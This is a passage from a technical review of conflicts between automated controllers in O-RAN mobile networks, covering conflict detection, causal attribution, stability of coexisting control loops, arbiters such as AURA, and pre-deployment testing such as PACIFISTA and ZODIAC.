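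With 450 samples and 600 rounds of training, the method recovered the graph perfectly as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that are reported. It detected implicit conflicts perfectly after only 200 rounds, but the study covered only conflicts between two controllers, not longer chains.

These results are weak evidence about live networks. The equations contain no term for traffic, weather or measurement error, so only the parameters can change a KPI. The researchers also chose the cutoff of 0.5 by trying several values and comparing the results with the true graph, which an operator would not have.

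*Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to train faster and remove the hand-picked cutoff. It has two small neural networks, one for parameters and one for KPIs. Each network turns every input into a list of 16 numbers, and the more closely a parameter's list aligns with a KPI's, the stronger the presumed link. A function called sparsemax then compares the alignment scores with one another and sets the weak ones to exactly zero, so nobody has to choose a cutoff.

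The team used 10,000 samples from the same artificial network. The table gives the median number of training rounds each method needed for a perfect F1 score:

| Method | Full graph | Implicit conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network, fixed cutoff | 49 | 208 |
| Two networks, fixed cutoff | 25–26 | 15 |
| Two networks, sparsemax | 8 | 2 |

However, Santos and colleagues trained the two networks on the correct answers. The artificial network has 28 possible links between its seven parameters and four KPIs, and training compared the model's scores with a table marking which links were real. The perfect scores therefore show that the model can reproduce links it has been given, not that it can find unknown ones. The speed comparison is also uneven if the rival method ran as originally published, because Zolghadr and colleagues trained it without those answers. Training rounds are in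 any case a poor measure for an operator. Adamczyk proposes judging detectors by their false alarms, missed conflicts and the time they take to detect and resolve a conflict.

Researchers use simulated networks because labelled data on conflicts is scarce. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz explain that most xApps are not open source, that running several together does not guarantee a conflict, and that operators cannot provoke every kind of conflict in a live network. Their generator, GenC, produces labelled conflicts among 5 to 50 xApps, and they report near-perfect classification on simulated data, 3.2 times faster than with rules. But because GenC creates both the conflicts and the labels, high accuracy on its data means that the classifications match GenC's own definitions of conflict.

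### From correlation to cause

A correlation does not show which of two quantities influences the other, or whether something else influences both. Sharma and colleagues tried to get closer to causes with a more realistic radio simulation of one base station and one user. In each of 1,000 runs, they randomly set the transmit power, bandwidth, number of PRBs and number of antennas, then recorded throughput, spectral efficiency (the data carried per unit of spectrum) and the share of data blocks received with errors.

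The best model predicted each KPI from the four parameters and explained between 94% and 99% of the variation. A technique called SHAP, which divides each prediction among the parameters, showed that power and bandwidth both mattered for spectral efficiency. An xApp that sets power and one that sets bandwidth could therefore be in indirect conflict.

SHAP also missed links that engineers would expect. Transmit power received a score of 0.55 for throughput, compared with 0.03 for PRBs and 0.02 for bandwidth. The researchers attribute the low scores to the effect of power masking the others. They varied power from 1 to 40 dBm, a factor of almost 8,000, so the ranking partly reflects how widely they varied each parameter. A detector that kept only the top-ranked link would have missed the connection between PRBs and throughput, which the carrier example depends on.

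For the links it kept, the team estimated that one more dBm of power raised spectral efficiency by 0.0025 on average, and that one more MHz of bandwidth lowered it by 0.0032. It also estimated how these effects varied with the state of the network, which could help an operator decide when a conflict is worth acting on.

Random settings make such estimates much easier. In a live network, controllers choose settings in response to conditions. An energy-saving xApp switches carriers off when traffic is low, so the operator's records would contain many quiet cells with carriers off and many congested cells with carriers on. A model trained on those records could wrongly estimate that switching carriers off prevents congestion. Statistical methods can correct for traffic if the operator has measured it, but no xApps ran in this simulation, so it did not test estimates made from settings that controllers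 had chosen. Wadud and colleagues found in their survey that none of the graph-learning studies has shown fully automatic discovery of links, or reliable results across vendors with closed software.

### Was it the controller or the crowd?

Even a complete graph would show only which controllers could have caused a KPI to drop. To attribute the drop to one of them, an operator has to estimate what the KPI would have been without that controller's action. Hou, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *What If We Had Used a Different App?* that once one app has run, the result another app would have produced under the same conditions can only be estimated. Their method, as the survey describes it, uses conformal prediction, which attaches error ranges to estimates. They tested it on logged data from an emulator and did not apply it to apps that run at the same time.

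*NetCause* (2026) deals with faults in large networks, but its procedure would also suit controller conflicts. A model first learns how incidents develop. For each suspected cause, the procedure deletes that one event from the recorded history, runs the model forward to the time of the damage and measures how much the prediction changes. The event whose removal changes the prediction most is the most likely cause. In the carrier example, this would mean deleting the switch-off and checking whether the model still predicts congestion. This would work only if the model had already learned that carriers affect throughput.

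Riggio's 2026 work addresses the problem for rApps. According to Wadud and colleagues, the method first finds when a KPI's behaviour changed. It then tests whether each rApp's past actions help to predict the KPI after accounting for the other actions. Finally, it uses a difference-in-differences comparison between the change in the affected cells and the change in similar cells where the rApp did nothing.

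Suppose throughput in a cell falls from 20 to 14 Mbit/s after a carrier is switched off, while in similar cells it falls from 20 to 17. Traffic then probably accounts for 3 of the 6 Mbit/s lost, and the switch-off for the other 3. In a mobile network, this comparison can understate the harm, because users who leave the affected cell may move to the cells used for comparison. If throughput in those cells drops to 15 as a result, the estimated harm falls from 3 Mbit/s to 1, even though the switch-off has harmed more users.

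When several rApps act at about the same time, it may be impossible to separate their effects in the data. Riggio's method then reports shared responsibility instead of identifying a single cause. This is more cautious than attributing the problem to the latest change, but it leaves the arbiter without a clear target. The survey rates the evidence for this method as strong, though that evidence comes from simulation. None of the 106 papers the survey covers demonstrates the whole sequence for an implicit conflict on a physical RIC: noticing an unrecorded side effect, identifying its cause, correcting it, and confirming that the network recovers.

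## Why can controllers that are stable alone oscillate together?

Two controllers can make a network swing back and forth even when each works well alone and both have the same goal. Whether controllers settle depends partly on how strongly each one reacts and how old its measurements are, so even a complete conflict graph is not enough to predict it.

### Two corrections for one error

Suppose a hypothetical cell carries 10 units of load more than its target, an error of 10. At each step, a controller measures the error and subtracts k times that amount, leaving 1 − k times the old error. Engineers call k the gain. With k = 1, the controller removes the whole error in one step. With k = 1.2, it overshoots, and the error goes from 10 to −2, then to 0.4. The error shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2.

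Now the operator adds a second copy, and neither copy takes the other into account. Each measures an error of 10 and removes 12, so the error becomes −14. Each then adds 16.8, and the error becomes 19.6. In general, N copies multiply the error by 1 − Nk at each step, so it settles only if k is below 2/N, which is 1 for two copies. At k = 1, either controller alone would remove the whole error in one step, but together they make it swing between 10 and −10 forever.

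Because the limit depends on N, adding a controller can destabilise the existing ones even though their rules stay the same. With k = 0.5, three copies halve the error at each step, although its sign alternates. With four, the error alternates at a constant size, and with five it grows until some parameter reaches the end of its range.

Controllers can also interfere with each other below the limit, because real measurements contain random error. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026), which studies an energy-saving rApp that shares cells with a load-balancing xApp, derives the effect for a single control loop. If we apply its formula to N controllers with a total gain of K = Nk, the variance of the fluctuations is K/(2 − K) times that of the measurement error. For one controller with k = 0.9, this factor is 0.9/1.1,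 or about 0.8. Two such controllers that use the same measurement are still stable together, but the factor rises to 1.8/0.2, or 9, which is 11 times as large.

### Old measurements lower the limit

Controllers rarely act on perfectly fresh data. If every measurement is one step old, the rule becomes:

new error = current error − K × previous error

This settles only if K is below 1, so the limit for each of N controllers falls from 2/N to 1/N. The same mathematics applies outside radio. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (Bartha, Garab and Krisztin, 2012) gives the same two limits, 2 and 1, for an animal population model that follows these equations near its equilibrium.

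The table shows what happens to an error that has stood at 10 for some time.

| Controllers | Data | Error after each step |
|---|---|---|
| One, k = 1.2 | Fresh | −2, 0.4, −0.1 |
| Two, k = 1.2 each | Fresh | −14, 19.6, −27.4 |
| Two, k = 0.6 each | Fresh | −2, 0.4, −0.1 |
| Two, k = 0.6 each | One step old | −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 |
| Two, k = 1.2 each, taking turns | Fresh | −2, 0.4, −0.1 |

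In the fourth row, the first step leaves an error of only −2, but both controllers still have the old measurement of 10, so together they remove another 12.

When the controllers take turns and use fresh data, as in the last row, each acts on data that includes the other's last change, so together they behave like a single controller. But each of two controllers then acts only every second step, and each of ten would act only every tenth.

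Old data also makes smooth correction slow. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) cites the exact condition for avoiding any swing. The total gain must be at most 1/4 with data one step old, and at most 4/27, or about 0.15, with data two steps old. With data one step old and a total gain of 1/4, an error of 10 falls to 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6, so it takes six steps to get below 1. With fresh data and a gain of 1, the error is gone in one step.

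An operator can shorten the delay by moving a controller closer to the radio. According to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026), a round trip between the distributed unit and an external controller can take longer than a scheduling decision allows, and running a dApp inside the base station can shorten the loop. But these limits depend on the delay counted in steps, so a controller that acts ten times as often on data a tenth as old responds faster without gaining any margin of stability.

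### When the goals are opposed

The copies above shared one target. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) studies two controllers with opposed goals and presents an arbiter, AURA, built to restrain them. The cell in the study divides its PRBs between two slices, which are shares of a network with separate service promises. Slice 1 needs low latency (short delays), and slice 2 needs a minimum throughput. A latency controller sets each slice's quota of PRBs, mainly to protect slice 1, and an energy controller caps the total. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales them all down in proportion.

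The conflict starts when slice 1's latency rises and the latency controller enlarges the slice's quota. Some of the cell's capacity is now idle, which the energy controller's rule counts as waste, so the controller lowers the cap. The lower cap raises latency again, the latency controller enlarges the quota further, and the loop repeats. Neither controller receives information about the other's goal.

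Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe this with two best-response maps, which give each controller's preferred setting for any setting of the other. Here q is slice 1's quota and C is the cap:

B_latency(C) = the smallest q that keeps latency within its limit

B_energy(q) = the largest C that keeps utilisation at or above its target

They argue that under heavy traffic both maps slope downwards, so a lower cap leads to a larger quota and a larger quota leads to a lower cap. The gain g is the absolute value of the product of the two slopes near the point where neither controller would change its setting. Suppose each PRB taken off the cap adds 1.5 PRBs to the quota, and each PRB added to the quota takes 0.8 PRBs off the cap. Then g = 1.2, and a quota that is 10 PRBs too large lowers the cap by 8 PRBs, which leads to a quota that is 12 PRBs too large.

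According to the paper's first proposition, if g is above 1 and the controllers act on old data, the system enters a limit cycle, a swing that repeats indefinitely. The swing is at least:

step size × (loop delay ÷ action period, rounded up)

This bound exists because a controller keeps stepping in the same direction until the effect of its first step appears in the data. In the experiment, each step was 2 PRBs, the controller acted every 5 seconds, and the estimated loop delay was 7 seconds. The controller would take two steps before the effect of the first appeared, so the smallest possible swing would be 2 × 2 = 4 PRBs.

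The paper only sketches the proof, and the sketch has a gap. The cell has finitely many possible settings, so its path must eventually repeat. The balance point is unstable, so the sketch treats this repetition as a cycle, but the system could also come to rest somewhere else. Two downward-sloping responses reinforce each other, so the excess quota grows in the same direction, from 10 to 12 to 14.4, until the quota or the cap reaches a limit and may stay there. A gain above 1 shows that the pair leaves the balance point, but the pair oscillates only if something also reverses the movement, such as a change in traffic or the energy controller's other rule, which raises the cap when utilisation is above 92%.

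Ko and colleagues summarise a clearer case from their earlier work, in which simple energy-saving and load-balancing rules alternate even though a setting exists that would serve all users. Suppose, for illustration, that load balancing leaves two cells at 55% load each, and the energy rule switches off a cell whose load is below 60%. The remaining cell's load then rises to 110%, so the energy rule switches the first cell back on. The balancer returns both to 55%, and the cycle repeats. Fresh data would not stop this, because the energy rule is based only on a cell's present load, not on where its users will go.

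### How AURA restrains the controllers

Under AURA, a controller cannot change a quota or the cap directly. It proposes the change to the arbiter, which applies three checks. The feasibility check requires the quotas to fit under the cap, the cap to fit within the cell's PRBs, and slice 1's quota to stay above a floor. The dwell-time check rejects a change to any setting changed within the last 8 seconds. The deadband check rejects changes smaller than 1 PRB. If proposals clash, the arbiter prioritises restoring a broken service promise, then throughput, then energy efficiency. It returns each rejected proposal with the reason.

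The dwell time has to be longer than the loop delay so that the effect of a quota change reaches the measurements before the quota can change again. This prevents the overshoot caused by old data. However, the protection applies to each setting separately, so a controller may still change the cap using measurements that do not yet reflect the latest quota change.

The second proposition is that the arbitrated system must eventually stop changing its quotas and cap. PRBs come in whole numbers, so there are finitely many combinations of these settings. Each admitted change is supposed to improve the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one. If every change leads to a better-ranked combination, the system can never return to an earlier one, and eventually no improving change is left.

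This proof is also only a sketch. It assumes that conditions stay the same, so a change in traffic can start a new sequence. It also assumes that every admitted change is an improvement. The arbiter checks PRB counts, timing and step size, but not whether latency or throughput improves, so this assumption depends on the controllers proposing sensible changes. The proposition guarantees a feasible resting point, but not necessarily a good one.

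### What happened in the AURA experiment

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran the system on OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G implementation, with one base station and two phones. The network software was real, but a simulator replaced the radio link and everything ran on one server. The cell had 51 PRBs, each wider than the 4G PRBs described earlier. The paper refers to autonomous AI agents, but both controllers followed fixed rules and changed their settings in steps of 2 PRBs.

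Each run lasted six minutes and included two periods of heavier traffic for slice 1. The team repeated the run five times for each arrangement. The table gives the averages, and the figures for swings exclude the first 40 seconds.

| | Fixed settings | Latency controller only | Both, no arbiter | Both, with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in slice 1's quota (PRBs) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Swing in the cap (PRBs) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
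| Swing in the cap, second traffic cycle only (PRBs) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Slice 2 below its throughput target (% of measurements) | 0.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 0.3 |
| Slice 1 above its latency target (% of measurements) | 82.8 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 92.9 |

AURA reduced the swing in the cap from 8.4 to 0.4 PRBs. It also reduced the starvation of slice 2 to 0.3%, from a range the paper gives as 40–55% without arbitration. The 55% comes from the runs with only the latency controller, and adding the energy controller lowered it to 40%, so the conflict cannot be the main cause of the starvation. The latency controller was already taking too much capacity for its own slice, and AURA stopped it.

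The evidence that the two controllers destabilise each other is also weaker than the paper suggests. The cap stayed fixed when the latency controller ran alone because that controller cannot change it. The team never ran the energy controller alone, and it might have moved the cap just as much in response to the changing traffic. Slice 1's quota, which the latency controller does set, moved more when that controller ran alone than when both ran.

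The paper's other argument is that the swing returned in the second traffic cycle. It did so in three of five repetitions; the five swings were 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 PRBs. A swing of 2 PRBs is a single step of the energy controller, and only one repetition reached the predicted minimum of 4 PRBs. The team did not measure g, so it is unclear whether the proposition's conditions held.

The feasibility check made 537 of the arbiter's 548 rejections, and the dwell-time check made the other 11. The deadband rejected nothing because the controllers' 2 PRB steps always exceeded the 1 PRB minimum. The experiment therefore mostly tests the feasibility check. That check breaks the loop because, as long as the quotas fit under the cap, the base station does not scale them down and a lower cap does not affect latency.

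It also explains why the system settled. The runs began with quotas of 22 and 18 PRBs under a cap of 48, which left 8 PRBs free. They ended with quotas of about 26 and 18 under a cap of 44, which left none. From there, the arbiter had to reject every request for a larger quota and every request for a lower cap.

The protected slice did not benefit from this. Its latency exceeded the 18-millisecond target in more than 80% of measurements under every arrangement, which the researchers attribute to the noisy simulated radio. The figure was highest under AURA, at 92.9%. When they switched off the controllers and fixed the settings at AURA's resting point, it was 87.0%, so the settings alone do not explain AURA's result. They suggest letting a controller request a larger quota and a higher cap in one proposal, but they have not tested this.

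### A stability test for any number of controllers

Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, offer a more general test. In their model, each SON function changes one parameter continuously, at a rate proportional to the gap between its KPI and its target. Near the point where every target is met, the model is linear:

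rate of change of θ = A × (θ − θ*)

Here θ is the list of parameters, and θ* contains the values at which every controller meets its target. The matrix A records how strongly each parameter affects each controller's KPI. A controller is stable alone if its diagonal entry in A is negative, but the whole set is stable only if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which a particular combination of errors grows or shrinks, so a single positive real part makes the system unstable.

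Take two controllers whose parameters deviate from their targets by x and y:

rate of change of x = −x − 2y

rate of change of y = −2x − y

Each controller is stable alone, because x shrinks when y is held at zero, and y shrinks when x is held at zero. But together they have eigenvalues of −3 and +1, so the combined system is unstable. If x is 1 and y is −1, x changes at a rate of −1 + 2 = 1 and y at a rate of −2 + 1 = −1, so both move further from zero. This happens because each parameter affects the other controller's KPI twice as strongly as its own controller's. For two controllers, the model becomes unstable when the product of these cross-effects exceeds the product of the controllers' effects on their own KPIs. This is the same as AURA's condition that g exceeds 1, as long as both responses slope the same way.

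In this model, the two controllers drift apart without oscillating. Two controllers that are stable alone can produce a growing oscillation only if something the model leaves out is present, such as delay, large steps or a third controller. Combes, Altman and Altman (2012) explain in *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks* that the continuous model matches real, stepwise controllers when their steps are small. It therefore misses the overshoot in the earlier arithmetic. Two controllers with k = 1.2 would settle if they acted continuously.

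Combes and colleagues modelled one cell with two controllers. One adjusted the amount of radio resources in use to keep the share of users with poor data rates at a target, and the other limited the number of new users to keep download times at a target. Together, the controllers were unstable over a large range of targets.

### The coordination matrix

To stabilise such a system, Tall and colleagues multiply A by a coordination matrix, so that each controller responds to a weighted mixture of several KPIs instead of only its own. If there are no restrictions on this matrix, the best choice is the negative inverse of A, which makes every error shrink independently at the same rate. In the example above, each controller would give a weight of −1/3 to its own KPI signal and 2/3 to the other's, because each parameter has more influence on the other controller's KPI.

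The mixture requires controllers to exchange measurements. Where base stations have no link, the method sets the corresponding matrix entries to zero and searches for the closest stable alternative. The researchers also prove that two controllers never need to exchange measurements, because changing the strength or direction of their reactions is always enough. But in the example, their formula reverses the second controller's reactions and halves their strength. The pair then settles, but if an operator switched off the first controller for maintenance, the second would move further and further from its target.

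The simulation had 19 cells and ran three functions in each of the seven central base stations, for 21 controllers in all. The first function balanced load by changing the strength of the pilot signal, which phones use to choose a cell. The second aimed to keep the share of blocked users at 2% by limiting new users. The third aimed to keep coverage at a target level by changing the power used for data.

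Without coordination, the busiest cell shrank but kept its data power high, which caused interference in neighbouring cells. Its own coverage became almost perfect while its neighbours' coverage collapsed. With the coordination matrix, the loads evened out in less than ten minutes and fewer users were blocked, but some stations missed their coverage targets. When the researchers gave coverage 20 times as much weight, it came closer to its targets, but the loads were no longer balanced. The coordinated system was stable, but the operator still had to choose between goals, as in SOCRATES.

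The matrix A is also hard to obtain. For the 21 controllers on seven base stations, it has 441 entries. The team calculated them from formulas in the simulation, but the operator of a real network would have to estimate them from measurements, for instance by moving each parameter slightly up and down. Tall and colleagues recommend separate estimates for each hour of the day because the effects change with traffic, which would bring the total to more than 10,000 entries.

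These estimates would go out of date if the controllers kept learning, since each one adapts to the others. According to *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), stability is hard to guarantee formally in O-RAN, partly for this reason and partly because conditions are random, measurements are incomplete and control loops run at several speeds. The paper recommends approximate safeguards, such as limits on how often and how far controllers may change a setting.

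### What each safeguard costs in speed

The simplest safeguard is a lower gain. An operator that expects up to ten controllers to react to one error could set each controller's gain to k = 0.1, so that all ten together remove the error in one step. But if only one controller is active, it takes 22 steps to reduce the error by 90%.

Ko and colleagues analyse this trade-off between fast response and small fluctuations for their energy-saving rApp, which adjusts the weight it gives to service quality according to measurements. For small steps, halving the step size doubles the response time but reduces the typical fluctuation by only about 30%. In their simulation of seven cells, the rApp took a median of 18 to 19 traffic cycles to return to its service target after a change in load, including a measuring window of ten cycles. That is almost three weeks if one cycle represents a day.

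A dwell time delays changes even when they are correct. AURA's controllers acted every 5 seconds, so with a dwell time of 8 seconds they could change the same setting only every 10 seconds. Five steps in the same direction would take 40 seconds instead of 20. Ko and colleagues used a dwell time of 300 seconds for switching cells on and off, which allows at most 12 switches per cell in an hour. If a crowd arrives just after a cell has switched off, the cell has to stay off for the rest of the five minutes.

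A dwell time may not end an oscillation either. Ko and colleagues point out that a cell can still reverse its last switch as soon as the time has passed. In the example with two cells at 55%, the dwell time would slow the cycle but not end it. A dwell time works better against overshoot from old data, provided it is longer than the loop delay. AURA's team measured part of that delay, about 0.27 seconds to put a change into effect, but estimated the time needed for sampling and observation.

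A deadband keeps controllers from reacting to measurement noise, but it reduces accuracy by leaving small errors uncorrected, and it doesn't stop a large swing. If two controllers with k = 1.2 ignore errors below 3, an error of 2 stays at 2, while an error of 10 still becomes −14 and then 19.6. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses deadbands for a different purpose, to test whether two controllers' targets are compatible.

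Control engineers often separate loops by speed. The fast loop settles before the slow one acts again, so the slow controller can treat the fast loop's response as complete. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024), a work of general control theory, gives a factor of five as the minimum separation and says the slowest subsystem limits the speed of the controller that coordinates them. At that ratio, if the fastest of four stacked loops responds in 1 second, the others must take at least 5, 25 and 125 seconds.

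The factor applies to a loop's response time, which may be much longer than the interval between its actions. In SOCRATES, the balancer acted 60 times as often as the handover optimiser, yet the hysteresis in cell 6 still kept changing. O-RAN's tiers do not guarantee a large enough gap in speed either, since ETSI sets no minimum ratio and an xApp and an rApp may both run one-second loops. Two xApps on the same platform may run at the same speed.

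*Sensitivity-Conditioning* (Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2021) proposes avoiding the wait by adding a term to the fast controller to anticipate the slow one's movements, so the two no longer need a large difference in speed. In a network with several vendors, this would require information about the slow controller that its vendor may not want to share.

An arbiter can also achieve stability by blocking most changes. *ACCoRD* (2026) describes one that learned its policy by trial and reward. In the run examined in detail, the arbiter rejected every conflicting change to the handover offset, and in nearly 64% of conflicts it rejected all the requests. There were significantly fewer ping-pong handovers and blocked calls than with the alternatives. The paper attributes these rejections to a reward that heavily penalised service disruptions, and acknowledges that the arbiter may also have blocked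 some useful changes.

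## Can conflicts be prevented before the controllers are installed?

An arbiter that keeps a network stable by rejecting most requests also rejects some useful ones, so operators have a reason to deal with conflicts earlier. They can test controllers before installing them and keep those that clash apart. Alternatively, developers can train controllers to work together. That would change current practice because, according to *Coordinating SON instances*, designers usually build SON functions as if no other function were running.

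The simplest precaution is never to run two xApps with opposed goals at the same time. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) consider this too restrictive for a large network. An xApp that maximises throughput assigns few PRBs when users request little data, which also suits an energy-saving xApp, so the two may clash only when traffic is heavy. Their framework, PACIFISTA, scores each pair of xApps separately for each set of conditions.

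### Testing each controller alone

For each test condition, the operator fixes the positions of the base stations, the number of users, their movements and traffic, and every parameter that the xApp under test does not control. The operator then runs the xApp alone in a sandbox, such as an emulator or an isolated part of the network, and records the settings it chooses and the resulting KPIs.

PACIFISTA turns these records into a profile. For each parameter and KPI, the profile contains a curve that gives the share of samples at or below each value. If an xApp assigned a slice 10 PRBs or fewer in 90% of samples, the curve's value at 10 PRBs is 0.9. A profile built from about 3,000 samples differed by less than 0.02 from one built from more than 60,000, so a fairly short test may be enough for one condition.

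A conflict graph identifies the xApps that could clash, and PACIFISTA then compares their curves in two ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two curves. If one xApp assigned 10 PRBs or fewer in 90% of samples and another did so in only 20%, the gap at that point is 0.7. This distance is good at revealing a difference but poor at showing how large it is, because it is close to 1 whenever two curves barely overlap. The area distance is the square root of the average gap over the whole range of values. The severity score averages the area distances for the KPIs the operator cares about, weighted if some matter more.

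Finally, the operator sets a tolerance between 0 and 1. PACIFISTA first admits every xApp that conflicts with none of the others. It then goes through the rest in order of priority and admits an xApp only if its score with each one already admitted is within the tolerance. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) points out that PACIFISTA does not choose between individual commands once the xApps are running. Other systems do this using a simulated copy of the network, or digital twin.

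Solo profiles have the great advantage of requiring few test runs. With 20 xApps, an operator needs 20 runs per condition, compared with 190 to test every pair and more than a million to test every possible combination.

### Eight xApps in an emulated Rome

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested eight xApps on Colosseum, a large radio emulator, with one base station and six users in a recreated part of Rome. The base station divided 50 PRBs among three slices: one for high-volume data, one for traffic that needs low latency and one for simple connected devices. Five of the xApps drew a new division of the PRBs at random every 250 milliseconds, and each xApp's draws varied around its own averages. The other three learned their policies by trial and reward. They shared the same goals, but one controlled the division of PRBs, another the scheduling rule within each slice, and the third both.

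The table gives the severity scores of the five random xApps for the high-volume slice:

| | xApp 2 | xApp 3 | xApp 4 | xApp 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xApp 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| xApp 2 | | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| xApp 3 | | | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| xApp 4 | | | | 0.00 |

For xApps 1 and 2, the area distance was 0.13 for throughput and 0.29 for the amount of data waiting to be sent, for an average of 0.21. If priority follows the numbering, a tolerance of 0.25 admits only these two. A tolerance of 0.5 admits the first four and excludes xApp 5.

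The zero for xApps 4 and 5 must be an error. If their profiles were identical, both would be equally far from xApp 1, but their scores against it are 0.33 and 0.59. An operator who relied on the printed zero would let xApps 4 and 5 run together whatever tolerance had been set.

Adding xApp 2 to xApp 1 reduced throughput in the high-volume slice by 16.4%, and adding xApp 5 instead reduced it by 31.8%. The paper also describes these figures as differences between solo runs, but they more likely come from joint runs. For xApps 1 and 5, the number of PRBs changed by only 26%. One of the two assigned about 5 PRBs when it ran alone, and their solo curves did not overlap, so the difference between solo runs would be much larger. The paper's introduction puts the throughput loss for this pair at about 50%, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

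In an eight-minute run, the team kept xApp 1 active and paired it with a different xApp every two minutes. The PRB allocation swung more widely when the second xApp's choices differed more from xApp 1's. This follows almost directly from the design, because two programs that keep overwriting one setting with different numbers will make it swing by roughly the difference between those numbers.

There is less evidence for realistic controllers. The abstract reports a 16% loss "even in the case of xApps with similar goals", but xApps 1 and 2 drew random numbers and had no goals. For the three learned xApps, the team reports the distances between profiles made while each ran alone, but no results from running them together.

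### What the severity score leaves out

A severity score measures how differently two xApps behave when each runs alone, not how they affect each other. The two identical controllers from the earlier arithmetic are stable alone but unstable together. Their solo profiles are the same, so PACIFISTA would give them a score of 0 and admit both.

The tolerance also applies only to pairs of xApps. A tolerance of 0.5 allows four xApps that all set the same PRB division, but no score measures their combined effect.

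A difference also does not always mean harm. In the low-latency slice, xApp 2 was associated with 51% more PRBs and 84% less data waiting to be sent than xApp 1. The change that hurt the high-volume slice helped this one, so the result depends on which KPIs the operator includes and how it weights them.

Choosing a sensible tolerance is also hard. A score of 0.59 is almost three times 0.21, but the throughput loss was only about twice as large. An operator willing to lose 10% of throughput therefore cannot read the right tolerance from these scores.

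### Predicting the joint result

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use the same solo profiles to predict KPIs directly. They start from the fact that when two xApps set the same parameter, the latest command counts. An xApp that sends commands more often should therefore determine the setting more of the time. The method mixes the solo curves with these weights:

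weight of an xApp = its commands per second ÷ all xApps' commands per second

Suppose an energy-saving xApp acts every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp every 10 seconds. The first sends five of every six commands, so the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. If the first assigns 10 PRBs or fewer in 90% of samples and the second does so in 20%, the predicted share when both run is 5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 20%, or about 78%.

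The paper's formula needs a correction when both xApps act at the same rate. If each acts once per second but one always acts 0.2 seconds after the other, the earlier command lasts 0.2 seconds and the later one 0.8 seconds, so their weights should be 0.2 and 0.8. The paper proposes substituting these durations for the intervals between commands in the formula. Because the formula gives longer intervals less weight, this would reverse the two weights.

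The test ran on Colosseum with one base station, three users and two xApps. One xApp lowered the number of PRBs in steps of 3 to save energy, and the other raised it in steps of 3 to increase throughput. The table gives Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances for the high-volume slice. The first row compares the profiles of the two xApps running alone, and the rows below compare the prediction with the measured result of running them together.

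| | PRBs | Throughput | Data waiting to be sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the solo profiles | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Prediction error, both acting every 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Prediction error, energy saving every 2 s, throughput every 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Prediction error, energy saving every 10 s, throughput every 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The throughput predictions are useful, with errors of a quarter to a half of the difference between the solo profiles. For waiting data, the error was larger than that difference in all three cases. No other choice of weights would have removed it, because every mixture lies between the two solo profiles and the xApps together produced a result that neither had produced alone. The area distances for waiting data were small, at 0.03 or less, so the mismatch probably affected only a narrow range of values.

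The largest error, for PRBs, has a similar cause. Each xApp raised or lowered the current number of PRBs by 3, so its result depended on where the other had left the setting. The energy-saving xApp also kept enough PRBs to meet users' requests, so the network seldom reached the low values in that xApp's solo profile. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when xApps react strongly to each other, and those pairs are the most likely to oscillate.

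### Searching for the conditions that cause a clash

A solo profile covers only the conditions that were tested. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) searches for the conditions most likely to cause a conflict, using only data from solo runs. The operator must first define the conflict, for example as total transmit power above a limit.

ZODIAC first trains some neural networks to imitate each xApp and others to predict how the mobile network responds. It trains several copies of each, because disagreement among the copies shows where there is too little data for a reliable prediction. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, then learns what sequences of network states normally look like. As the model generates new sequences from random noise, ZODIAC steers each step towards more severe conflict while penalising physically implausible results and uncertain predictions.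 ZODIAC then gives the operator a ranked list of starting states and user movements to try in a simulator with both xApps running.

Because the imitated xApps respond to a shared network state, this can reproduce some of the feedback that the mixture of solo profiles leaves out. But Fang and colleagues prove that one part stays hidden. They split the next network state into four effects, plus random noise:

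next state = baseline + effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

The interaction is zero whenever either xApp is absent. Suppose throughput is 20 Mbit/s at baseline, 18 when only xApp A runs and 17 when only xApp B runs. If the effects add up, throughput with both running is 15. With an interaction of −7, it is 8. Both results are consistent with the solo data, however much of it is collected. ZODIAC's models in effect assume that the interaction is zero. The paper's guarantee on conflict severity therefore requires a known limit on the size of the interaction, which cannot be found from solo data either.

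The team tested the search on three conflicts in a simple simulator with three base stations and five users, and on a fourth in a detailed O-RAN simulator with ten users. The table shows how many of each method's 20 highest-ranked conditions produced a real conflict when both xApps ran.

| Conflict | ZODIAC | Best rival search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 91.0% | 85.5% | 11.5% |
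| Indirect | 82.5% | 77.5% | 12.0% |
| Implicit | 78.0% | 71.0% | 7.5% |
| Direct, detailed simulator | 75.0% | 68.5% | 5.5% |

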